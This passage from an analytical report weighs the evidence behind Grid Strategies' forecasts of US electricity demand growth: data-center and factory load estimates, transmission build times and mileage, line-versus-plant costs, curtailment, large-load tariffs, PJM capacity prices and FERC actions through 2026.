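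The simplest explanation is that most factories don't use enough power to change a regional forecast, as Wilson and colleagues also suggest. If 900 factories added 20 GW, they would average 22 MW each, while proposed data centers averaged 300 MW. A few factories are much larger, such as the 480 MW semiconductor plant that New York was planning for.

Wood Mackenzie estimated somewhat less, up to 15 GW over the next few years. It expected about 3.5 GW from battery factories, 7 GW from solar factories and 3 to 5 GW from semiconductor plants. For the solar figure, it assumed that companies would build only 7% of the proposed cell capacity and 25% of the proposed wafer capacity.

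Hydrogen plants that use electricity to split water could become very large loads. The United States had only 116 MW of this capacity in 2024, with another 657 MW under construction and 3.8 GW planned. Over three-quarters of the planned investment was in Texas. In November 2025, ERCOT's forecast still included about 8 GW of hydrogen load growth by 2030, more than twice the capacity planned nationwide a year earlier. That looks optimistic, especially since federal support had become uncertain.

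The title *Strategic Industries Surging* refers mainly to AI, semiconductors and batteries. If AI accounted for 70% of the 90 GW, it would add 63 GW, about half of the 128 GW. Wood Mackenzie's estimates for semiconductors and batteries would add 6.5 to 8.5 GW, or 5 to 7%. Together, the three industries would make up a little over half of the forecast, or less if the 90 GW is too high. The rest includes oil and gas production, vehicle charging, ordinary growth and data centers used for work other than AI. The 2025 edition named data centers in its title instead.

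### Data-center estimates in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Wilson and colleagues lowered their estimate of data-center growth from over 90 GW to about 80 GW. They had cut the PJM and Georgia Power updates by a combined 9.9 GW, which is enough to explain the change.

In November 2025, Grid Strategies attributed about 90 GW of the new 166 GW total to data centers, or 55%. It attributed 30 GW to industry and manufacturing, 10 GW to oil, gas and mining, and 30 GW to everything else. The total was 38 GW higher than in December 2024, but the data center figure had not changed. Planners were adding data centers to their forecasts that year, so the unchanged figure is further evidence that the original 90 GW was too high.

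Wilson and colleagues thought the new 90 GW was also too high, by about 25 GW. They compared it with about 60 GW of projects that the tracking service Cleanview listed as opening by 2029, and with 65 GW that the investment bank TD Cowen had projected from chip shipments. Neither benchmark is very strong. Cleanview may have missed some projects, and its 60 GW total holds only if those it listed open on time and reach full power by 2030. TD Cowen's projection dated from mid-2024.

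The table compares these estimates with two from 2026. The growth figures for Smith and colleagues and for the research firm BNEF come from subtracting earlier use. For BNEF, the earlier use is Smith and colleagues' estimate for 2025.

| Estimate | Growth (GW) | Total in 2030 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, December 2024 | over 90, 2024 to 2029 | not given |
| Wilson and colleagues, April 2025 | about 80, 2024 to 2029 | not given |
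| Wilson and colleagues, November 2025 | about 90, 2025 to 2030 | not given |
| The same, adjusted to benchmarks | about 65, 2025 to 2030 | not given |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 (average use) | 52, 2024 to 2030 | 74 |
| BNEF, July 2026 | about 91, 2025 to 2030 | about 118 |

Smith and colleagues forecast energy use, so their figures need converting before they can be compared with peak demand. Large data centers in Dominion's territory use 82% as much power on average as at their peak. At that ratio, 52 GW of average growth becomes about 64 GW at the peak, which supports the lower figure of 65 GW. Smith and colleagues' range for total use in 2030 is wide, though, at 521 to 843 TWh. Assuming that AI servers work harder when answering users' requests and draw more power when idle raises the main forecast of 649 TWh by more than 20%.

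BNEF's forecast supports the utilities' estimates instead. Its model, which also starts from chips, puts total US data-center demand at about 118 GW in 2030 and 207 GW in 2033 (Walton 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*). The 2030 figure is about 91 GW above the roughly 27 GW in use in 2025. The conclusion that utilities were overestimating data-center demand by 25 GW is therefore less certain than it was in November 2025.

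BNEF also raised its forecast for 2035 quickly, from about 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW in December 2025 and 194 GW in July 2026, based on figures in James's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). EPRI, the power industry's research institute, also raised its range by 60% in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), and now projects that data centers will use 9 to 17% of US electricity by 2030.

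Smith and colleagues calculate that data centers would account for 33% of growth in electricity use from 2024 to 2030, far below their 55% share of growth in the utility forecasts of peak demand. They subtract their own data-center forecast from NERC's forecast of all electricity use and treat the remainder as other growth. If NERC's forecast includes more data centers than theirs, the remainder is too large and the 33% is too low. The calculation implies that all other electricity use will grow by 24% in six years, which seems unlikely after two decades of very slow growth.

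Some of the new demand will not reach the grid. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes developers planning their own gas plants, often as a temporary measure, because grid connections take too long. In the November 2025 report, Wilson and colleagues cite Wood Mackenzie data showing that only 9% of planned data centers include on-site generation, but that these make up a third of planned capacity. PacifiCorp, a western utility, had stopped including new data centers in its forecasts because it expected them to supply their own power.

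## Whether the grid was ready: the report's argument and the replies

The delays that led data center developers to plan their own gas plants were also central to Grid Strategies' warnings about the grid. The firm had concluded in its 2023 report that the grid "is not prepared for significant load growth", according to Urgent Communications. In December 2024, Wilson and colleagues built on this warning to argue for new transmission lines.

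Wilson and colleagues argued that a new customer can connect to the grid in one or two years, while a new power plant takes over four years and a new transmission line even longer. Growth of 3% a year would require six times as much planning and construction. If utilities could not keep up, AI, semiconductor and battery companies might not get enough power, and the United States could lose economic and geopolitical leadership. Lines between regions could provide capacity for less than $300 million per GW of new load, while power plants near the new customers could cost billions per GW. They therefore wanted more large transmission lines, and permitting reform to make them possible.

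### Build times

The build times for plants and lines are well supported. In their November 2025 report, Wilson and colleagues cited a Berkeley Lab estimate that new generation takes five years on average from connection request to operation, and they gave six to ten years for building large lines. Wood Mackenzie gave five to ten years for planning new infrastructure.

Some lines take longer. *Fewer New Miles* (Shreve, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) describes Cardinal–Hickory Creek, a 102-mile line from Iowa to Wisconsin that MISO approved in 2011. Developers finished it in 2024, after years of litigation over its route through a wildlife refuge. But three shorter lines, in North Dakota, Ohio and Texas, were approved in 2022 and completed in 2024. Each was inside one state and one utility's territory, so there was less to dispute about permits and costs.

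The estimate of one or two years for new customers is less certain. In December 2024 it was given as the time needed to connect a customer, but in November 2025 it was given as the time needed to build the customer's facility. A finished data center may still have to wait for power. In 2024, SPP was already designing a separate connection process because a lack of generation was delaying large customers.

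The build times also weaken the case for large lines as a response to the 128 GW forecast. A line that takes six to ten years to build and starts in December 2024 opens between 2030 and 2034, after the forecast ends. To help in the meantime, Wilson and colleagues recommended faster upgrades in 2025. Dynamic line ratings, which adjust a line's limit to the weather, take one to three months to install and can increase the line's capacity by 20 to 40%. Replacing a line's wires with better ones takes one to three years.

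### "Six times" the construction

Wilson and colleagues did not explain how they calculated "six times", but it matches the ratio of the growth rates. US electricity use grew by 0.5% a year from 2001 to 2024, according to *Strategic Perspectives on U.S. Electric Demand Growth*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The forecast growth of 3% a year is six times that. The November 2025 report gives "more than six times" alongside energy growth of 5.7% a year and a recent rate of 0.9%, a ratio of 6.3.

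Growth in demand is a poor guide to how much construction is needed, because companies kept building plants while demand was flat. Developers added 36.6 GW of large-scale generating capacity in 2025, based on federal data in pv magazine's *US adds 26.6 GW of solar in 2025 as renewables dominate* (2026). Building six times as much would add about 219 GW a year, while peak demand is forecast to grow by about 26 GW a year.

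However, solar made up most of the 2025 additions and produces little on summer evenings, when demand can still be high. Utility Dive reported that FERC expected 32.4 GW of coal and gas plants to retire in the three years to November 2028 and considered only 22.7 GW of new gas plants highly likely. Solar, wind and batteries would have to make up most of the difference and also meet the growth in demand. The need for dependable new capacity was therefore large, even though "six times" overstates total construction.

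### Miles of new transmission line

To illustrate the slow pace of construction, Wilson and colleagues wrote that the United States built 55 miles of high-capacity line (at least 345 kilovolts) in 2023. Their November 2025 report gives 322 miles for the same year and 888 for 2024.

| Source | Miles in 2023 | Miles in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, December 2024 | 55 | not given |
| Shreve and colleagues, 21 July 2025 | not given | 322 |
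| FERC's revised data, July 2025 | about 450 | 888 |
| Wilson and colleagues, November 2025 | 322 | 888 |

The 322 miles was originally the count for 2024, so the November 2025 report appears to have assigned it to the wrong year. Two days after publishing *Fewer New Miles*, Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025), the advocacy coalition that supported it, explained that FERC had revised its data for both years. The best figure for 2023 is therefore about 450 miles, eight times the number in the December 2024 report, which used the FERC data available at the time.

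The revision also undermines another comparison. Shreve and colleagues wrote that developers had built only 416 miles of line above 115 kV in 2024, less than half the 911 miles NERC had projected for lines above 100 kV. In the revised data, lines of 345 kV and above alone total 888 miles.

Construction in 2024 was still far below the nearly 4,000 miles built in 2013, and even that year's total may have been unusually high. Utility Dive reported that FERC counted 371 miles of new 345 kV line and 2 miles of 500 kV line from January to November 2025. Later revisions could raise those numbers too.

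The November 2025 report compares these totals with a need for about 5,000 miles a year. Shreve and colleagues derived this benchmark from a Department of Energy study. It found that the cheapest grid for 2050 would have at least 2.1 times the transmission capacity of 2020. They started from roughly 150,000 GW-miles of existing capacity, a measure that multiplies each line's length by the power it can carry. Adding 110% over 30 years means 5,500 GW-miles a year, or 5,000 miles if each line carries about 1.1 GW. Higher-voltage lines carry more, so fewer miles would be needed. The federal study also had a different purpose from a five-year load forecast. Its cheapest grid was high in renewables, as pv magazine USA's *Transmission build last year was at one fifth the pace needed* (2025) points out.

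Counting only new high-voltage lines leaves out most transmission work. The Department of Energy's draft *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026), which also counts upgrades and rebuilt lines, found that utilities energized 8,700 to 12,500 circuit-miles a year from 2016 to 2023. But much of this work adds little capacity. FERC (2025) listed storm and fire hardening as the largest category of projects due by the winter of 2025–26. CSIS estimated that transmission and distribution spending was roughly $25 billion a year, and that 90% of it went to local and reliability projects that did little or nothing to help serve new demand.

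Planners had begun to approve larger projects. Wilson and colleagues counted over $50 billion of transmission investment approved or expected in 2024, including $21.8 billion in MISO and about $13 billion in Texas. Most of these lines were still years from completion.

### Lines or power plants

Wilson and colleagues gave no source or calculation for their figure of $300 million per GW. Their 2025 report describes plans for 765 kV lines costing about $10 billion for 1,250 miles in Texas and $15 billion for 1,800 miles in SPP, or roughly $8 million a mile. If such a line let two regions exchange another 3 GW, the budget at $300 million per GW would be $900 million, which would pay for about 110 miles. The estimate is plausible for short links between neighboring regions but looks too low for long lines.

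A transmission line can substitute for a power plant only when the region at the other end has electricity to spare. Regions often have some to spare because storms and heat waves reach them at different times. Grid Strategies estimated in 2023 that stronger links between regions could reduce the need for generating capacity in Texas and the eastern grid by 137 GW. But data centers run around the clock, so they need more energy all year, not only at the peak, and many would still need new generation somewhere.

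Other studies support some interregional lines. In 2024, NERC identified 35 GW of prudent additions to the capacity between regions. Grid Strategies and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that each dollar spent on these additions would bring $4.30 to $5.80 in benefits. Slides on the National Academies website give a return of $1.60 to $1.80 per dollar for a broader national expansion. The estimates may differ partly because NERC focused on the places where links are most useful.

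### National leadership and the interest in transmission

CSIS's *Powering the Commanding Heights* also argues that the most strategically valuable industries depend unusually heavily on electricity. This supports the claim that a power shortage could slow them, but not the claim that the United States would lose its leadership, because a company that cannot get power in Virginia may build in another state or generate its own.

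Gramlich has made the same case by comparing the United States with China. The Niskanen Center, a policy advocacy group, quotes him as saying that China had completed more than 8,200 miles of ultra-high-voltage line in the 2020s and the United States only 375. The US figure must cover only some high-capacity lines, because even the average before FERC's revisions was 350 miles a year for lines of 345 kV and above from 2020 to 2023, as Utility Dive reported in 2024.

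Grid Strategies has a professional interest in transmission. Gramlich (2025), in *Testimony of Rob Gramlich*, told a Senate committee that the firm provides research on the transmission grid and power markets. Americans for a Clean Energy Grid, which supported the firm's mileage studies, promotes a larger high-capacity grid. The load report's sponsor, the Connected Grid Initiative, presumably has similar aims, judging by its name, but Grid Strategies does not describe the initiative's aims or funding on the series page. These interests are a reason for caution about the $300 million figure, which has no published basis, but they matter less for the build times, which other organizations support.

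### Delaying or curtailing new customers

CSIS disputes that demand growth is mainly a threat to reliability. Utilities can refuse to connect a data center until they have the equipment to serve it, so demand can grow only as fast as the grid allows. CSIS attributes the Texas blackouts during Winter Storm Uri mostly to poorly weatherized gas supplies and power plants. Its analysis seems to predate the December 2024 report, so it was not a direct reply.

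Wilson and colleagues disagree with CSIS less than it first appears. CSIS considers underbuilding the main risk because the country would lose jobs and investment if projects were delayed, and it also recommends more interregional lines. Wilson and colleagues worried that utilities might not be able to maintain reliability or accept all the forecast demand. CSIS addresses the concern about reliability better than the concern about accepting demand.

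Utilities could also connect data centers that agree to use less power when supply is short. They build the grid for a few peak hours, and average US load is only about 60% of the peak. Duke University's *Rethinking Load Growth* estimated that the existing system could serve 76 GW of new load if those customers gave up 0.25% of their potential annual energy use, and 126 GW if they gave up 1%. For a data center that would otherwise run at full power all year, 1% equals about 88 hours of complete shutdown, though the cuts would usually be partial and spread over more hours.

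The 126 GW nearly equals the forecast growth, but it is an upper estimate of what flexibility could do. The Duke study did not model limits on local transmission lines, and not every customer would agree to curtailment. Wilson and colleagues noted that most large computing operations other than cryptocurrency miners show little or no response to electricity prices. Backup generators or batteries could let a data center use less grid power without stopping its computers, but they would add cost.

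### Who pays if the demand does not arrive

Other customers are more likely to have to pay for unused lines and plants when a forecast is deliberately high, as Georgia Power's was. CSIS replies that overbuilding was unlikely and that spare transmission capacity would eventually be useful, as lines from the 1940s to 1960s supported later growth. This argument is more convincing for transmission lines than for power plants, and customers would still pay for the lines until they were needed.

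Wilson and colleagues argued in 2025 that interregional lines reduce the cost of forecasting errors. If one region's demand forecast is 1 GW too high and its neighbor's is 1 GW too low, a line lets the neighbor use the first region's spare capacity. But this doesn't help much if a downturn in AI investment makes both forecasts too high.

Utilities were also asking large customers for stronger commitments. The December 2024 report describes a settlement for Indiana Michigan Power, where data centers could provide over half of revenue. Regulators approved the tariff in February 2025. It applies to customers of at least 70 MW at one site or 150 MW across several, and has these main terms:

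- a contract of at least 12 years, after an initial period in which the customer's load grows
- a minimum charge based on 80% of the contracted capacity or the customer's previous peak
- collateral or proof of creditworthiness
- an exit fee, capped in the settlement at five years of minimum charges

A data center with a 500 MW contract would have to pay for at least 400 MW, even if it used less. If it left with eight years remaining, the exit fee would cover up to five of those years. The tariff therefore protects other customers from much of the loss but not all, especially since lines and power plants usually last much longer than 12 years.

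Requirements for long contracts were becoming common. Oregon passed a law requiring contracts of at least ten years, and Dominion proposed 14-year contracts with collateral of $1.5 million per MW. Some customers were also paying for their own connections. The developer Vantage agreed to fund all of a proposed $1.4 billion line to its Wisconsin data center.

Existing customers were still paying for some of the growth. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that customers in seven PJM states had paid $4.4 billion for transmission upgrades tied to data centers, as reported in Energy Central's *PJM customers paid $4.4B last year for data center transmission upgrade*. By November 2026, regulators had ordered Dominion to assign some transmission costs directly to data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on Transmission*.

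### When data centers disconnect at once

A data center can also cause problems even when a utility has enough power to serve it. A lightning strike can briefly lower the voltage on a line, and data centers switch to backup power to protect their computers. If several do this together, the grid suddenly has more generation than demand, and operators must correct the imbalance almost immediately. Cryptocurrency miners can cause similar swings when they all respond to a change in price, and training an AI model can change a data center's load within seconds.

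By late 2024, ERCOT had seen sudden drops in load of up to 400 MW, which grid operators considered manageable. Wilson and colleagues warned that proposed data centers of more than 1 GW could cause severe reliability problems. In 2025 they cited a 450 MW data center that had reduced its load to 7 MW within 36 seconds. Solving this would require equipment that keeps data centers connected through small disturbances, not only more power plants or transmission lines.

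In 2024, NERC had only a task force on the issue. It issued an industry alert in September 2025 and a draft guideline for large loads that November, and Wilson and colleagues expected mandatory standards to follow.

### Capacity prices and federal action

PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand is high. The cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion for the year starting in June 2025, and then to $16.1 billion in the next auction. The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market group, attributes the increase to higher load forecasts, citing Canary Media. If so, customers can pay for forecast data centers that aren't yet using power and may never open. Grid Strategies estimated that connecting new plants faster could have saved PJM customers up to $7 billion in the $14.7 billion auction.

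The federal response in 2026 focused more on connecting large customers than on building transmission lines between regions. In February, FERC said it would take no action on NERC's study of the 35 GW of interregional additions (Behr and Camacho (2026), in *FERC brushes off transmission study mandated by Congress*). On 18 June, it ordered major grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads, which it said appeared inadequate for data centers. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would impose its own solutions if the operators did not act (Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, by Sorg and Paullin (2026), reported that the orders did not go as far as the Trump administration wanted.

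PJM had planned to curtail large customers without matching new generation. In October FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that the curtailment provision intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

In November PJM proposed studying new power plants and large customers together in a one-year review. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that other operators' proposals covered flexible load, customers that bring their own capacity, and cost transparency. PJM's proposal could reduce the mismatch that Wilson and colleagues described between connecting customers and connecting plants, but a faster review would not shorten the time needed to build plants or lines.
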